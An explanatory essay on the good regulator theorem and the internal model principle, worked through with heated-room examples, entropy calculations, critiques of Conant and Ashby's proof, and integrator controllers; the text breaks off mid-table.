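# The Good Regulator Theorem and the Internal Model Principle: Does Control Require a Model?

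## Regulators, models and the question at issue

The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle are two mathematical results about control, meaning keeping some quantity where someone wants it. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked on cybernetics at the University of Illinois, published the first in 1970 in a paper whose title states the claim, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In 1976 the control engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the second, that a certain kind of controller can remove error completely only if it contains a copy of the process behind the disturbances. Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have since cited one or both as proof that anything that copes well with its surroundings must carry a model of them. Others think the results don't show this. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use the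 word "model" in at least six ways.

### A heated room

When a thermostat and heater control the temperature of a room, engineers call the room the plant, meaning the thing under control. The thermostat and heater together are the regulator, or controller, which acts to keep an outcome, here the room's temperature, where the occupants want it. A disturbance is an outside influence that would push the temperature away from that level if the regulator did nothing. An introductory control course at the University of Illinois lists the usual disturbances for a thermostat: doors opening and closing, changes in the outdoor temperature, and the number of people in the house.

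Regulation can be described with three variables. S is the state of the system that the regulator has to deal with, such as the rate at which the room is losing heat, which might be one, two or three kilowatts. R is the regulator's output, in this case the power of the heater. Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. The temperature stays constant if the heater supplies as much heat as the room loses, and drops if it supplies less. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) applied the same scheme to an airport, with aircraft positions and fuel levels as S, events in the control tower as R, and everything that can happen at the airport, good or bad, as Z.

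A regulator can respond to a disturbance in two ways. In feedforward, it measures the disturbance. For example, a sensor on the outside wall registers a cold front, and the heater comes on before the room cools. In error feedback, it measures the gap between the actual and desired temperatures, so the room has to cool a little first. Conant and Ashby, who called feedforward "cause-controlled" regulation, illustrated the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production when the blood cools, which is error feedback. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. They thought error feedback "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", since it always leaves some variation in the outcome.

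That verdict is a bit harsh on feedback, which responds to a drop in temperature whatever the cause, while feedforward helps only against disturbances that someone thought to measure. A feedback controller that lets the temperature drop at first may also bring the error back to exactly zero and hold it there, which is the kind of regulation the 1976 theorem concerns.

To compare how steady different regulators keep an outcome, Conant and Ashby used entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over every possible outcome z. Suppose the room ends every evening either warm or cold. If each happens half the time, the entropy is one bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If the room is warm nine evenings in ten, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. It is zero if the room is always warm or always cold, since low entropy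 means only that the outcome is predictable, and someone still has to choose which outcome the regulator should produce.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby had given the intuition that a good regulator blocks the flow of information from disturbance to outcome. In his example, reproduced in the blog post *Cybernetics Regulation in Biological Systems Selection 7* (2019), a buyer tests two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The buyer cannot tell from the better bath's record what heat or cold reached it.

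In probability, a posterior is the probability distribution over the system's state once the regulator has received some information. Suppose a window is open one evening in ten, and a draught sensor trips on 90% of the evenings when the window is open and 10% of the evenings when it is closed. When the sensor trips, the probability that the window is open rises from 10% to 50%. In machine learning, a policy is the rule a regulator or agent uses to choose its output from the information it has received, such as "full power whenever the sensor trips". The rule may involve chance. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a distribution over the next action.

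### Craik's small-scale model

The idea that minds work by models is older than either theorem. The web page *What are mental models?* traces it to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as forming a diagram of a state of affairs and experimenting on it mentally. The version that later writers cite most comes from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) used "model" to mean "any physical or chemical system which has a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it predicts the height of the water by adding up oscillations of various frequencies, as the tide does.

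Craik described thinking as a process with three steps. A person translates outside events into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into outside events. A bridge designer can find out this way whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. An animal that carried a small-scale model of its surroundings and its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to dangers before they arrived.

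The book, the only work Craik published before dying in 1945, offered a hypothesis about the brain. Craik supported it by observing that modelling is "one way that 'works'", but allowed that minds might work in other ways too. The argument therefore does not rule out an animal that gets by without a model. Conant and Ashby set out to rule out that possibility, writing that their theorem made compulsory the modelling that had so far been optional.

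### What a proof would be good for

Conant and Ashby wrote for both engineers and brain scientists. An engineer who starts on an airport's traffic-control system by modelling the traffic may worry that the sponsor will call the model a waste of money. If every good regulator must be a model, the engineer need not worry. The result mattered more for brain scientists. People had often suggested that the brain models its environment, but only as a possibility. With a proof, experimenters would know what to look for. Conant and Ashby thought it would also found a "theoretical neurology", in which researchers could measure how efficiently a brain does what it has to do, much as hydraulic engineers can judge the heart as a pump.

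People who study AI systems have since become a third audience. Developers train an AI system by rewarding or correcting what it does, and nobody writes its inner workings by hand, so people who want to know what such a system knows would like to infer it from performance. The post *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* describes the kind of result they want, a selection theorem, which would let them infer something about a system's inner structure from the behaviour that training or evolution selects for. They hope to learn when capable behaviour implies a world model, a representation of how the environment's state changes with each action. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that if capable agents must have one, this bears on how to build general AI systems and how to make them safe and interpretable. In AI policy, Chin, Chiodo and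 colleagues (2026) cite the 1970 theorem in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* to support the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model.

All of this depends on what kind of model the proof establishes, because an engineer's simulation of air traffic is very different from a fixed pairing of situations with responses.

### Six things "has a model" can mean

Researchers still use "model" loosely. Zhu calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous". *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants in passing that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses "internal model" for anything from full small-scale models like Craik's to the nervous dynamics of the worm *C. elegans*, which mostly predetermine how it switches from one way of moving to the next. The heated room helps to separate at least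 six meanings of "model".

In the weakest sense of having a model, the regulator's output is a function of the system's state. For example, a heater supplies two kilowatts whenever the room is losing two, and three whenever it is losing three. Conant and Ashby write that the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". The regulator doesn't need to store or predict anything.

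Control engineers say a controller has a model when its own dynamics copy those of the exosystem, the outside process that generates the disturbances or the signals to follow. Suppose the outdoor temperature rises and falls on a 24-hour cycle. A controller with a model in this sense has a 24-hour rhythm of its own, so it keeps raising and lowering the heat in step with the weather even while the error stays at zero. It need not contain a copy of the room. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, names Craik as a forerunner, along with the river pilot who taught Mark Twain to "steer by the shape that's in your head".

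A model can also be something that an observer attributes to a regulator. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, ask whether an observer can assign a belief to each of the regulator's internal states so that the beliefs change over time as a consistent reasoner's would. Their example of a good thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. Suppose it switches the heater on just below 20 and off just above 24. An observer might interpret "heater on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 24, and "heater off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 25. Both beliefs stay true while the thermostat works. Here the regulator has a model to the extent that its states encode beliefs, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator is a model because its behaviour mirrors the system's. A drawback of the newer definition is that the model depends as much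 on the observer's interpretation as on the thermostat.

The fourth meaning is about storage. Suppose a controller receives a weather forecast in the morning but learns only in the evening whether the occupants want the room warm, cool or cheap to heat. It has to keep something from the forecast in memory. If each posterior over the evening's weather produces exactly one memory value, and different posteriors produce different values, then the memory stores the posterior in some code. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wanted a result like this because the original shows less than its title suggests. According to Wentworth, it shows that a good, noise-free regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then acts on it. A regulator can behave like that one but work quite differently inside.

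A model may also be something that an outsider can compute from the agent's choices. For example, an outsider could repeatedly ask a heating agent to predict whether opening the window will take the room below 18 °C at most n times in twenty or more than n times, changing n each time. The value of n at which the agent switches predictions indicates roughly how likely it treats the event as being. Richens and colleagues derive a procedure that recovers an approximate world model from an agent's policy. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it does not establish whether the agent ever consults such a model.

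In the most demanding sense, which is probably the closest to Craik's and to ordinary speech, a model is a representation that the agent itself uses to predict. A controller with such a model might calculate how the room will cool overnight under several heating schedules and pick the cheapest schedule that has the room warm by seven. The philosopher Imran Thobani holds in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a genuine model must make predictions about the target system that an agent can use to succeed.

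These meanings of "model" differ even in simple cases. Suppose a heater with a fixed output of two kilowatts is in a room that always loses two kilowatts. The heater's output is a constant function of the room's state, and an observer can attribute to it a single unchanging belief that all is well, but it predicts nothing. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about the heater and still disagree about whether it has a model.

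### Sufficient, useful, necessary

People often confuse three claims about models and control. One is that having a model is enough for good control. This is false on any reading, since a controller could contain a perfect simulation of a room and still fail to keep it warm because the heater is too weak. Some people make a similar mistake when they use the good regulator theorem to argue for machine consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* replies that the theorem gives a necessary condition for regulation, not a sufficient condition for experience.

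Hardly anyone denies that models are useful. Craik, for example, argued that trying out a bridge in the head is cheaper than trying it out in steel. But a model used to design a controller need not be part of the controller. According to teaching slides on process control from UC Santa Barbara, feedback control does not require a mathematical model of the process, although one can be very useful to the engineer designing the controller. An engineer can simulate a building in detail to choose the settings of a thermostat that contains no simulation. Conant and Ashby's paper moves quickly from the designer who builds a model to the regulator that is one.

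The disputed claim is that good control requires a model. Showing that a controller can succeed by using a model does not establish this, because other controllers might succeed without one. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes this point about a standard result in machine learning. Researchers have known for decades that an agent with incomplete information can act optimally by keeping a posterior over the state of the world and using it to choose actions. The proofs are constructive. They show one way to act optimally and leave open whether an optimal agent could be built differently.

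A claim that control requires a model also depends on the standard of good control, since a model could easily be necessary by one standard and unnecessary by another. Conant and Ashby require the lowest possible entropy, Wonham requires an error that goes to exactly zero, and Virgo and colleagues require only that a room's temperature stay within its range. Nayebi uses regret, the gap between an agent's success rate and the best achievable rate.

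### The positions

Conant and Ashby hold that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Control engineers following Francis and Wonham show that a controller must contain a copy of the external dynamics under stricter conditions, including error feedback and exact regulation. Critics such as Thobani reply that both results define "model" so broadly that a bicycle's suspension or a rock on a beach would count as one. Sceptics point to controllers that work well with no apparent model inside. Virgo and colleagues answer that an observer can interpret every good regulator as holding beliefs about its environment, though some of those beliefs will be trivial. Wentworth thinks a regulator must build a model when its memory is limited and its later tasks vary enough. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent good enough at many multi-step goals must have learned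 a world model. Researchers who examine trained networks directly treat the question as empirical, and investigate what a network contains and whether it uses that content as knowledge.

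## Conant and Ashby: every good regulator is a model of its system

Conant and Ashby took their definition of regulation from Gerd Sommerhoff, who published it in *Analytical Biology* in 1950. The definition adds the sets D and G to S, R and Z. D contains the disturbances, which at an airport include snow and mechanical emergencies. G contains the outcomes that count as good. Their main example is a hunter firing at a pheasant. D includes the angle of the bird's approach, any awkwardness in the hunter's stance, and the wind. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R covers what goes on in the hunter's brain, and G is the set of events in which the shot hits. The hunter regulates well if R and S combine to give an event in G whatever the disturbance.

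Conant and Ashby also wrote this as a formula, ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ, which has puzzled readers since. Here φ gives the system's state for each disturbance, ρ gives the regulator's response, and ψ gives the outcome for each pair of state and response. ψ⁻¹(G) is the set of all pairs with good outcomes, and the formula requires the regulator to always choose a response that forms one of these pairs with the current state. *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016) describes the formula in much the same way, as picking out the regulator's good moves in a game against a disturber.

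The proof doesn't use this definition, however. Conant and Ashby mentioned two other ways of scoring a regulator, by the root-mean-square size of the outcomes on a numerical scale or by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z). They chose entropy because it still works when people can sort outcomes into kinds but can't measure them, as with the species of fish that a trawler catches. From then on, "successful regulation" means that H(Z) is as low as possible. They conceded that a mathematician could devise cases where the measures give different results, but thought them similar in ordinary use.

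After that change, the argument no longer uses the set G. A hunter who misses every pheasant has an outcome entropy of zero, just like a hunter who hits every one.

Conant and Ashby also limited the rest of the paper to feedforward, although they expected much of it to hold for error feedback.

### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby found "model" much harder to define than "regulation". A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is obviously a model. A relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights probably is too, and so is a subway map that gets only the connections right. A flow of electrons through conducting sheets can model underground water in Arizona. They saw no natural boundary where such examples stop being models. They then tried the mathematical idea of isomorphism, roughly a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, but found that it had about as many versions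 as "model" did. They recognized that someone could assert almost anything and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions", and critics have since accused them of doing so. Still, they thought one case deserved special attention.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator of a system produces outputs R that are a function of the system's states S, written R = h(S). The regulator therefore always gives the same response to the same state.

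The proof takes as given a probability distribution p(S) over the system's states, the function ψ that fixes the outcome for each state and response, and a regulator described by the probability p(R|S) of each response in each state. Together these determine p(Z) and therefore H(Z). A regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(R|S) gives a lower H(Z).

Most of the proof is a lemma showing that under an optimal regulator, each state leads to only one outcome. Suppose instead that in some state the regulator sometimes chooses r1, which gives outcome z1, and sometimes r2, which gives a different outcome z2, where z1 is at least as likely as z2 overall. Choosing r1 slightly more often in this state, and r2 slightly less, would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. (Moving a small amount of probability from an outcome with probability b to one with probability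 a changes the entropy at a rate of log₂(b/a), which is negative when a is bigger. If the two are equal, a move in either direction lowers the entropy.) So the regulator wasn't optimal.

An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but always choosing the same one would not change H(Z). If it does this in every state, each state determines one response, so p(R|S) is a mapping. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator.

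The result follows more quickly from the concavity of entropy. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its outcome distribution is a mixture of theirs in the same proportions. Because entropy is concave, the mixture has at least as much entropy as the deterministic policies have on average, so it can't have less than the best of them. With three states and two responses, there are 2³ = 8 deterministic policies, and at least one must do as well as any random policy. Geometrically, the random policies fill a solid with the deterministic ones at its corners, and a concave function on such a solid reaches its minimum at a corner.

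Conant and Ashby assumed for convenience that all optimal regulators produce the same p(Z). This version, which argues from concavity, doesn't need that assumption. Any other concave score would give the same result, so the theorem has little to do with control in particular.

### A heater that never comes on

Suppose a room ends each evening either cold (z1) or warm (z2). On the 50% of evenings that are frosty (s2), the room ends cold whether the heater is on or off. On the 20% that are mild (s3), it ends warm either way. On the other 30%, which are cool (s1), the room ends cold if the heater stays off (r1) and warm if it comes on (r2).

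| On cool evenings the heater is | Room ends cold | Room ends warm | Entropy of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| off (r1) | 80% | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| on or off by coin flip | 65% | 35% | 0.93 bits |
| on (r2) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit |

The numbers illustrate the lemma's argument. Under the coin flip, cold is already the more likely outcome, so keeping the heater off on more of the cool evenings lowers the entropy until it is off on all of them. On frosty and mild evenings the setting doesn't matter. One optimal policy is therefore "always off", which involves no randomness and so is as simple as the theorem requires. This policy is a constant mapping from states to responses, so by the standard of the 1970 paper it counts as a model of the system being regulated.

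Three other deterministic policies do equally well. One turns the heater on when there is a frost, to no effect, and another turns it on in mild weather. The policies differ in what they do on most evenings, but each counts as a model.

The occupants would not be happy with any of them, since the room is cold four evenings in five. If they want warmth, the heater should come on when the evening is cool. This policy makes the room warm on half of evenings instead of a fifth, but it has the highest entropy in the table. Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) borrows a more extreme case from a primer by Daniel Scholten, in which a thermostat reliably holds a room at 350°F. Harwood concludes that low entropy is often necessary for good regulation but not sufficient. In the cold room it isn't necessary, because the occupants prefer the policy with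 the most entropy.

If the climate changes so that half of all evenings are mild and only a fifth are frosty, leaving the heater off on cool evenings splits the outcomes evenly and gives 1.00 bit, while turning it on makes the room warm 80% of the time and gives 0.72 bits. The best choice on a cool evening has reversed, although nothing about cool evenings is different. Changing the distribution over S can therefore change the optimal regulator, contrary to a remark in Harwood's explainer. The remark holds when some policy can make the outcome certain, as in the explainer's numerical example, because such a policy has zero entropy in any climate, but it doesn't hold in general. Conant and Ashby correctly expected h to change as the statistics of the system drifted, and inferred that a slowly changing system needs a time-varying model.

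### Where the proof falls short of the title

The mathematician John Baez tried to work out what the paper proves in a 2016 blog post called *The Internal Model Principle*. The paper uses basic notation in nonstandard ways, and Baez could not find a clear statement of its hypotheses or its conclusion, so he guessed at the essential core of the theorem. His version is far from what the paper's title and abstract describe.

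According to the abstract, a regulator that is as successful and simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism is usually one-to-one, so anyone who knew the regulator's output could work out the system's state. But h may send many states to the same response, and in the cold room it has to, because there are three kinds of evening and only two settings. Conant and Ashby claim a closer relationship when the regulator and the system receive the same input i. If σ(i) is the system's state and ρ(i) is the regulator's response, they require ρ(i) = h[σ(i)] for every i, which still allows h to be constant.

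The title also refers to *every* good regulator, whereas the theorem covers only the simplest ones. A heater that stays off on cool evenings and flips a coin on frosty ones achieves the minimum entropy of 0.72 bits, yet it isn't a mapping. Conant and Ashby admit this just after the proof, calling the optimal regulators that aren't models "all unnecessarily complex". However, the only complexity their proof removes is randomness. By that standard, a heater that consults an enormous table of weather records is as simple as one with a single wire, if neither acts randomly.

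Another gap is that the paper's diagrams allow information to reach the regulator by several routes, but the proof writes the policy as p(R|S), as if the regulator could read the system's state directly. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth objects that Conant and Ashby replace the problem they had explained with a different one without telling the reader.

The difference matters because the conclusion can fail when the regulator has only imperfect information about the state. Suppose half of all nights are frosty and a forecast is right nine times in ten. The room is comfortable if the heater is on high in a frost and on low otherwise. With the wrong setting, it is too cold on frosty nights and too hot on the others. Following the forecast is the best available policy, with an outcome entropy of about 0.57 bits, against 1 bit for leaving the heater permanently on either setting.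 But the heater is on high on only nine in ten frosty nights, so R is not a function of S. The paper's definition therefore excludes this regulator, though it includes a heater left permanently on one setting, because a constant is a function of S.

Readers also disagree about whether the theorem applies to ordinary thermostats. In a comment on Harwood's explainer, Richard Kennaway pointed out that a room thermostat measures the room's temperature, Z, and nothing about the disturbances in S. Kennaway concluded that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats or any other controller that senses what it controls. Harwood replied that one can unroll the loop into time steps, so that the thermostat reads the temperature at one step and affects it at the next. Kennaway rejected this, arguing that time is continuous and that an unrolled loop is still a loop.

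The time steps don't help the theorem much, even though they seem harmless for something as slow as a room. If S is what the thermostat reads now and Z is the temperature a minute later, the theorem requires only that the thermostat respond consistently to what it reads, which even the cheapest one does. Wentworth argues similarly in the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that Conant and Ashby intended the result to apply to several arrangements, and that its content is trivial for feedback control.

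These gaps have drawn harsh criticism. Wentworth writes that the paper's title and summary may be "the most misleading" he has seen on any mathematical paper. Harwood thinks the mathematics is neat, but agreed with a surprised reader that it "has nothing to do with modelling". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the paper's spirit as inspirational for many and uses the idea of a model as an isomorphism as a reference point for its own definition. But it finds the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks, partly because the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

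### Can entropy stand in for what people want?

The cold room example suggests that low entropy is a poor measure of success. Decision theorists would normally use expected utility instead. They give each outcome z a number u(z) for how desirable it is, and look for the policy with the highest average u(z). Wentworth regards the choice of entropy as unfamiliar more than mistaken. He argued in a comment thread that Conant and Ashby placed hardly any restriction on Z, so a designer can choose a Z whose entropy tracks what people want.

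Attaching random noise to bad outcomes makes them add to the entropy. Suppose that whenever the room ends up cold, someone flips ten coins and records the results as part of the outcome. Each cold evening then contributes ten extra bits of entropy. If the heater is off on cool evenings, the total is 0.72 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.72 bits. If it is on, the total is 1.00 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.00 bits. The regulator that produces the lowest entropy is now the one the occupants want.

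Another commenter noticed that the match isn't exact, because the sum still includes the entropy of the original outcome. If a cold evening added only half a bit, leaving the heater off would still give the lower total, 1.12 bits compared with 1.25. The commenter worked out a correction that cancels this extra entropy by making the amount of noise also depend on how probable each outcome is. The correction is a bit strange, since the regulator's own policy affects those probabilities. It's easier to add more coins. The original outcome contributes at most one bit in this example, so with enough coins the preference for warmth outweighs it.

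This shows that a theorem about entropy can cover more than keeping things constant. It doesn't repair the 1970 proof, as Wentworth agreed in the same thread. Conant and Ashby assumed that the state and the response determine the outcome exactly, and the added coin flips violate that assumption. Someone also has to decide that cold is bad before any coins are flipped, and that judgement disappeared from the paper along with the set G.

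### Repairs for a regulator that can't see everything

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth first makes a small repair by giving the regulator information X that determines the state S, instead of S itself. The original proof still works, and the theorem now has a little more content. Suppose X consists of the outdoor temperature and the day of the week, while the room's heat loss, S, depends only on the temperature. The simplest optimal heater must then ignore the day and behave as if it had worked out the heat loss from X and discarded everything else.

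The next repair drops the assumption that X determines S, and replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility. For each x that it might observe, the regulator should choose the response r that maximises

Σ u(z) p(z|r,s) p(s|x), summed over all states s and outcomes z.

The observation x appears only in p(s|x), the posterior over the system's state. Two observations that lead to the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and a regulator gains nothing by responding to them differently. If simplicity rules out such pointless variation, the simplest optimal regulator's response depends only on the posterior. For example, if a radio forecast and a newspaper forecast are equally reliable, the heater should treat them alike. The heater that follows a fallible forecast, which the original definition excluded, now qualifies.

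Wentworth was not sure whether the same holds for minimum entropy. Expected utility is a sum over cases, so the regulator can find the best response to each observation separately. But entropy depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, so the best response in one case can depend on what happens in the others. In the cold room example, the best setting for cool evenings reversed when mild evenings became common.

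*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) covers regulators that see an observation X, which may be only a partial guide to the system's state S. The outcome may depend partly on chance even when S and the regulator's response R are known. Harwood concludes that a regulator that minimizes the entropy of the outcome and has no unnecessary complexity always responds to a given observation in the same way, and responds in the same way to any two observations that give the same posterior distribution over S.

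The proof uses the concavity of entropy twice. Suppose that on seeing x the regulator chooses r1 with probability q and r2 otherwise. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always chose r1 on seeing x, and B the distribution if it always chose r2, with its behaviour in every other case unchanged. The actual distribution is qA + (1 − q)B. If A and B differ, this mixture has more entropy than at least one of them, so the regulator can lower the entropy by always making the corresponding choice. If A and B are the same, randomising has no effect on the distribution of outcomes, so the regulator doesn't need to do it.

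Now consider the case where x and x′ lead to the same posterior but the regulator responds to x with r1 and to x′ with r2. Because the posteriors match, the resulting distribution is again a mixture, here of the distributions it would produce by using r1 for both and by using r2 for both. One of those uniform policies must do at least as well as the original. This argument addresses Wentworth's worry about interactions between cases because it considers the whole distribution at once. The proof also covers the coin-flipping construction, since outcomes may now be random.

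Harwood describes the theorem as "behavioural" rather than structural because, like the original, it does not specify how the regulator works internally. A good regulator may even give the same response to every observation.

In the comments, a critic asked for a practical example of a system the theorem describes, and objected that it leaves out time and that entropy has nothing to do with where the outcome settles. Harwood answered that the theorem is a toy model, more useful for studying optimisation than for building thermostats. Harwood added that a thermostat could average 25°C by spreading the room's temperature evenly between −25°C and 75°C, but one that kept to a narrower range around 25°C would be better. The critic replied that a thermostat with an equally narrow range around 40°C would be worse. Harwood suggested that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might have been a better name,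 but thought it was too late to change it after 55 years.

A more deflationary view is that results of this sort hardly need proving. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a post by a graduate student, derives them from the general statistical fact that a probability distribution over outcomes is the smallest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to those outcomes. The post adds that maximising utility requires even less, because a regulator can choose a policy using only how good each one is, without information about which outcomes it will produce. Wentworth endorsed this view of the original theorem in a comment, and "at least somewhat" endorsed it for the revised version, which includes the stronger theorem about regulators with limited memory.

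### What defenders can still claim

Readers who stopped at the title are partly to blame. The abstract limits the claim to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", and the comments after the proof discuss the regulators that it misses. The theorem is also of some use because, as Conant and Ashby point out, it reduces the search for the best regulator to a search among mappings from S to R. An engineer with three states and two responses needs to check eight policies instead of infinitely many, because choosing responses at random would not keep the outcome steadier.

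A reader of Wentworth's post credits someone called Vivek with a version that gives the result more substance. In many systems, most details of the state and of the regulator have no effect on the outcome. If the outcome depends only on certain "consequential parts" of each, then the consequential parts of a good regulator are a function of those of the system. This is closer to how people use models, which leave out what doesn't matter, but the function can still be constant.

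None of this supports the conclusion that Conant and Ashby cared about most. They wrote that there could "no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment: it must". Their theorem shows at most that a brain would respond to the same state in the same way each time if it saw the relevant state perfectly and minimised the entropy of some outcome without needless randomness. A reflex could meet that description, so an experimenter hoping for a theoretical neurology would not learn from the theorem what to look for in the brain.

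Others defend the paper as the beginning of a research programme. In *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary for a Santa Fe Institute collection of foundational papers, the physicist James Crutchfield revisits it in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics, which studies how processes store and use information. He sees today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics. In his view, a main lesson of twentieth-century mathematics and physics is that prediction and design are inherently difficult, with chaos as a leading example. That makes it more pressing to know how a regulator copes with a system it can't fully predict. The 1970 proof doesn't address this problem because it assumes the regulator can see the system's state.

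Crutchfield's own research addresses part of what was missing. Ashby used "requisite variety" for the range of situations a regulator must be able to handle. In *Leveraging Environmental Correlations* (2016), Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield separate information as surprise from information that a system has stored and can act on. They then ask how many different histories an adaptive agent must be able to recognise in its surroundings to gain a thermodynamic benefit. In the 1970 proof, the regulator responds to one state and the process ends, so the past has no role. Asking which histories an agent must tell apart is much closer to asking what a regulator must remember.

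The most ambitious attempt to rebuild the theorem is Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025). Ruffini accepts that the original has loose definitions and a proof that doesn't clearly establish its main claim. He replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest computer program that prints a string x. A string of a thousand zeros has a very short program, while a record of a thousand coin flips almost certainly doesn't. Ruffini can therefore score a single run of events without assuming probabilities for the system's states. For long records from a statistically stable source, the complexity per symbol approaches the entropy rate, so the two measures agree where both apply.

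In this framework the world W and the controller C are both programs. The controller is good if the world's output is simpler with the controller on than with it off, and Δ is the reduction in bits. The controller contains a model of the world if knowing C shortens the shortest description of W, and the number of bits saved is the mutual information M(W:C). This definition of a model is stricter than one that requires only a mapping. For example, a heater that never comes on has a very short program, so it can carry hardly any information about anything.

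Ruffini then asks which pairs of programs could have produced the output, starting from the assumption that a program's probability halves with each extra bit of length. The main theorem is that, given the observed output with the controller on,

Pr(W, C) ≤ c × 2^(M(W:C) − Δ),

where c is a constant. The reasoning is fairly short. The world's program can print the complicated output on its own when the controller is off, so W must be at least about that long. A long W makes the pair improbable, unless W and C share enough structure for a short program to describe both. Each bit by which M(W:C) falls short of Δ halves the upper limit on the pair's probability.

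Ruffini takes this to mean that good regulation makes a low M exponentially unlikely. However, the bound applies to one pair at a time, and there may be very many pairs. For example, a machine might print random digits unless someone holds down a switch, in which case it prints zeros. A controller that just holds down the switch achieves a very large Δ but contains almost no information about the digits. Each such machine is very improbable under the theorem, but there is a different one for every possible string of digits, and together they may not be improbable. Ruffini grants that a simple output from a single run can't prove that the controller and the world share information, and recommends looking for a large Δ that persists across many tasks. This controller would pass that test too if every task involved a machine with the same switch.

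## Control engineers: exact regulation needs a copy of the outside dynamics

Francis and Wonham worked on a different problem from Conant and Ashby. They assumed that disturbances never stop but follow a fixed rule, like a steady draught or a daily temperature cycle, and asked what a controller needs to bring the error to exactly zero. According to their internal model principle of 1976, a controller that does this even when the plant's parameters shift must use error feedback and contain a copy of the dynamics of the exosystem, the outside system that generates the disturbances. The review *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) quotes the original requirement for "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals".

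The internal model principle requires the controller to contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbance, not of the plant, whereas Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem concerns only a regulator's outputs.

Engineers had used simple cases of the principle for decades. Wonham traces the mathematics of linear feedback to work completed at Bell Telephone Laboratories by the 1930s. That work showed that a controller using error feedback alone can reduce the final error only by reacting very strongly to it. Adding an internal model removes the error completely with a moderate reaction, but makes the controller more complicated.

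### One plant, several controllers

Take a plant with a single variable x, the gap between a room's actual and desired temperature, which changes according to

x′ = −x + u + d.

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes, u is the controller's output and d is the disturbance. The term −x makes the gap close when u and d are both zero. With no control and a constant disturbance d = 1, x settles at 1.

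Proportional control makes the controller's output a multiple of the error, for example u = −9x. The equation becomes x′ = −10x + 1, so x settles at 0.1. A gain of 99 instead of 9 would reduce this to 0.01, but no finite gain makes it zero. If x were zero, u would be zero too, and nothing would cancel the disturbance. Very high gains also amplify sensor noise, and they make the temperature oscillate if there is any delay in the loop.

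An integrator adds up the error over time. Call the running total η, so that η′ = x, and let u = −4η. The total stops changing only when x = 0. With d = 1 it settles at 0.25, which makes u = −1 and cancels the disturbance exactly. If d were 2, it would settle at 0.5. The controller's design assumes that the disturbance is constant but doesn't require knowing its size in advance. This assumption is built into the integrator's equation, which becomes η′ = 0 when the error is zero, matching the equation d′ = 0 for a constant disturbance.

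When the disturbance is sin(t), the same integrator does worse than plain proportional control. It leaves the temperature swinging with an amplitude of 0.32 instead of 0.10, because it is always correcting for a level that has already changed.

What works here is a controller that oscillates at the frequency of the disturbance. Control engineers would write it as 4s/(s² + 1), where s stands for taking a rate of change. To find how strongly a component responds to a sine wave of frequency ω, they replace s with iω, where i is the square root of −1, and for a constant signal they set s to zero. At ω = 1 the denominator is zero, so the response is infinite, meaning that the controller can produce a steady sine wave with no input at all. Written out in full, it has two internal variables:

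η₁′ = η₂, η₂′ = −η₁ + x, u = −4η₂.

With x = 0, these are the equations of an undamped pendulum making small swings, and they also generate sin(t), so the error vanishes. The frequency is built into the controller, and the error sets the amplitude and timing as the controller settles.

The table gives the size of the error that remains after each controller has settled.

| Controller | d = 1 | d = sin(t) | d = sin(1.1t) |
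|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
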